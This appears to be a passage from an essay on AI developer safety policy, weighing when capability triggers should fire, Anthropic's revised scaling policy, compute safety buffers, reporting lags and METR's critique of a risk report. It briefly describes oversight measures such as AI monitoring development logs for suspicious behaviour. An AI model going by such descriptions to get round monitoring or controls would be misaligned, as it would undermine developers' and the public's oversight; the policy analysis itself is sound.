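If acting late harms society 20 times as much as acting early, the trigger should fire at a probability of 1/21, or about 5%. A developer that bears all the harm of acting early but only a tenth of the harm of acting late faces a ratio of 2 to 1, and would wait until the probability reached a third. This is a reason not to let developers alone set the required level of proof, even well-meaning ones. The roughly 40% chance from METR's interval would justify acting in either case.

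The right probability also depends on what the trigger requires the developer to do. When Anthropic meets its threshold for AI research, it plans to log all critical development work, have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour, carry out ambitious security projects, and publish risk reports with outside review. These measures are much less burdensome than stopping work, so there is little reason to demand strong evidence before starting them.

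Anthropic's earlier policy required it to stop training past a certain threshold unless it could be certain that its AI would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic dropped this requirement in February 2026, arguing that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, so the public bears the downsides of the pause without becoming safer. The current policy requires a delay only in some situations, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead in highly capable models and cannot yet make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk.

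The company has since voluntarily accepted part of that burden. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models in November so that safety and security measures could keep up. Customers lose access to those models even if the models would have caused no harm. A pause in releases also does not slow research inside the company, where AI that speeds up AI research is used.

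### Safety margins and judgement

Developers can answer most objections to benchmark scores by saying that no single score decides anything. They set warnings below the real danger level, combine tests with expert opinion, and leave the conclusion to people who have seen all the evidence. In their review, Kevin Wei and colleagues found weaknesses in human baselines that are a good reason for this caution. Anthropic made a similar case in 2024, when it stopped relying on tests specified in advance. It argued that such tests could miss new risks or prove too strict, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand.

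Safety margins are meant to give companies time, but companies set them in units of capability, so the time they provide depends on how fast capability grows. Anthropic once kept a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in the policy's example, the buffer lasts log(6) / log(9) of a year, or about ten months. If it grows 81-fold a year, which is double the exponential rate, the buffer lasts about five months. Anthropic removed the figure in 2024, saying the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. That may be true, but outsiders cannot check whether a company is keeping to its buffer if the company does not state the size.

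Regular reporting has the same problem. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its models as of a date up to 30 days earlier. Just before the next report appears, the information in the last one can be seven months old. Time horizons that double every 3.6 months would nearly quadruple in that time. However, the policy requires an extra analysis within 30 days if Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, so the delay should be shorter for the riskiest models if the company recognizes them.

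Critics object that a judgement is much harder to check than a score. METR (2026) reviewed the research section of Anthropic's February report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey. METR criticized the survey's sample size and question wording, and noted that people have difficulty estimating how much AI speeds them up. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company is asking for trust after abandoning many earlier commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, replies that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy, and that the old version only gave the impression of a binding promise.

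The events of 2026 support the critics' objection about access more than their objection to the use of judgement. A fixed cut-off at two would have let August's 1.97 pass, though someone with judgement and access to the data could see that the difference between 1.97 and two meant little. But only METR had that access, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy still make the final determination.

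Companies could share some of this evidence with the public, or at least with regulators, without revealing research secrets. Chan and colleagues propose that companies track how researchers spend their time, how often AI makes or informs high-stakes decisions, how spending divides between staff and computing, and how many AI errors human reviewers miss. They don't expect any one of these to measure automation accurately, and for commercially sensitive figures they suggest confidential reports to governments or industry-wide totals. If a company also published its estimated speed-up with an interval and a reference period, as METR did, readers could apply a stricter or looser threshold than the company's own.
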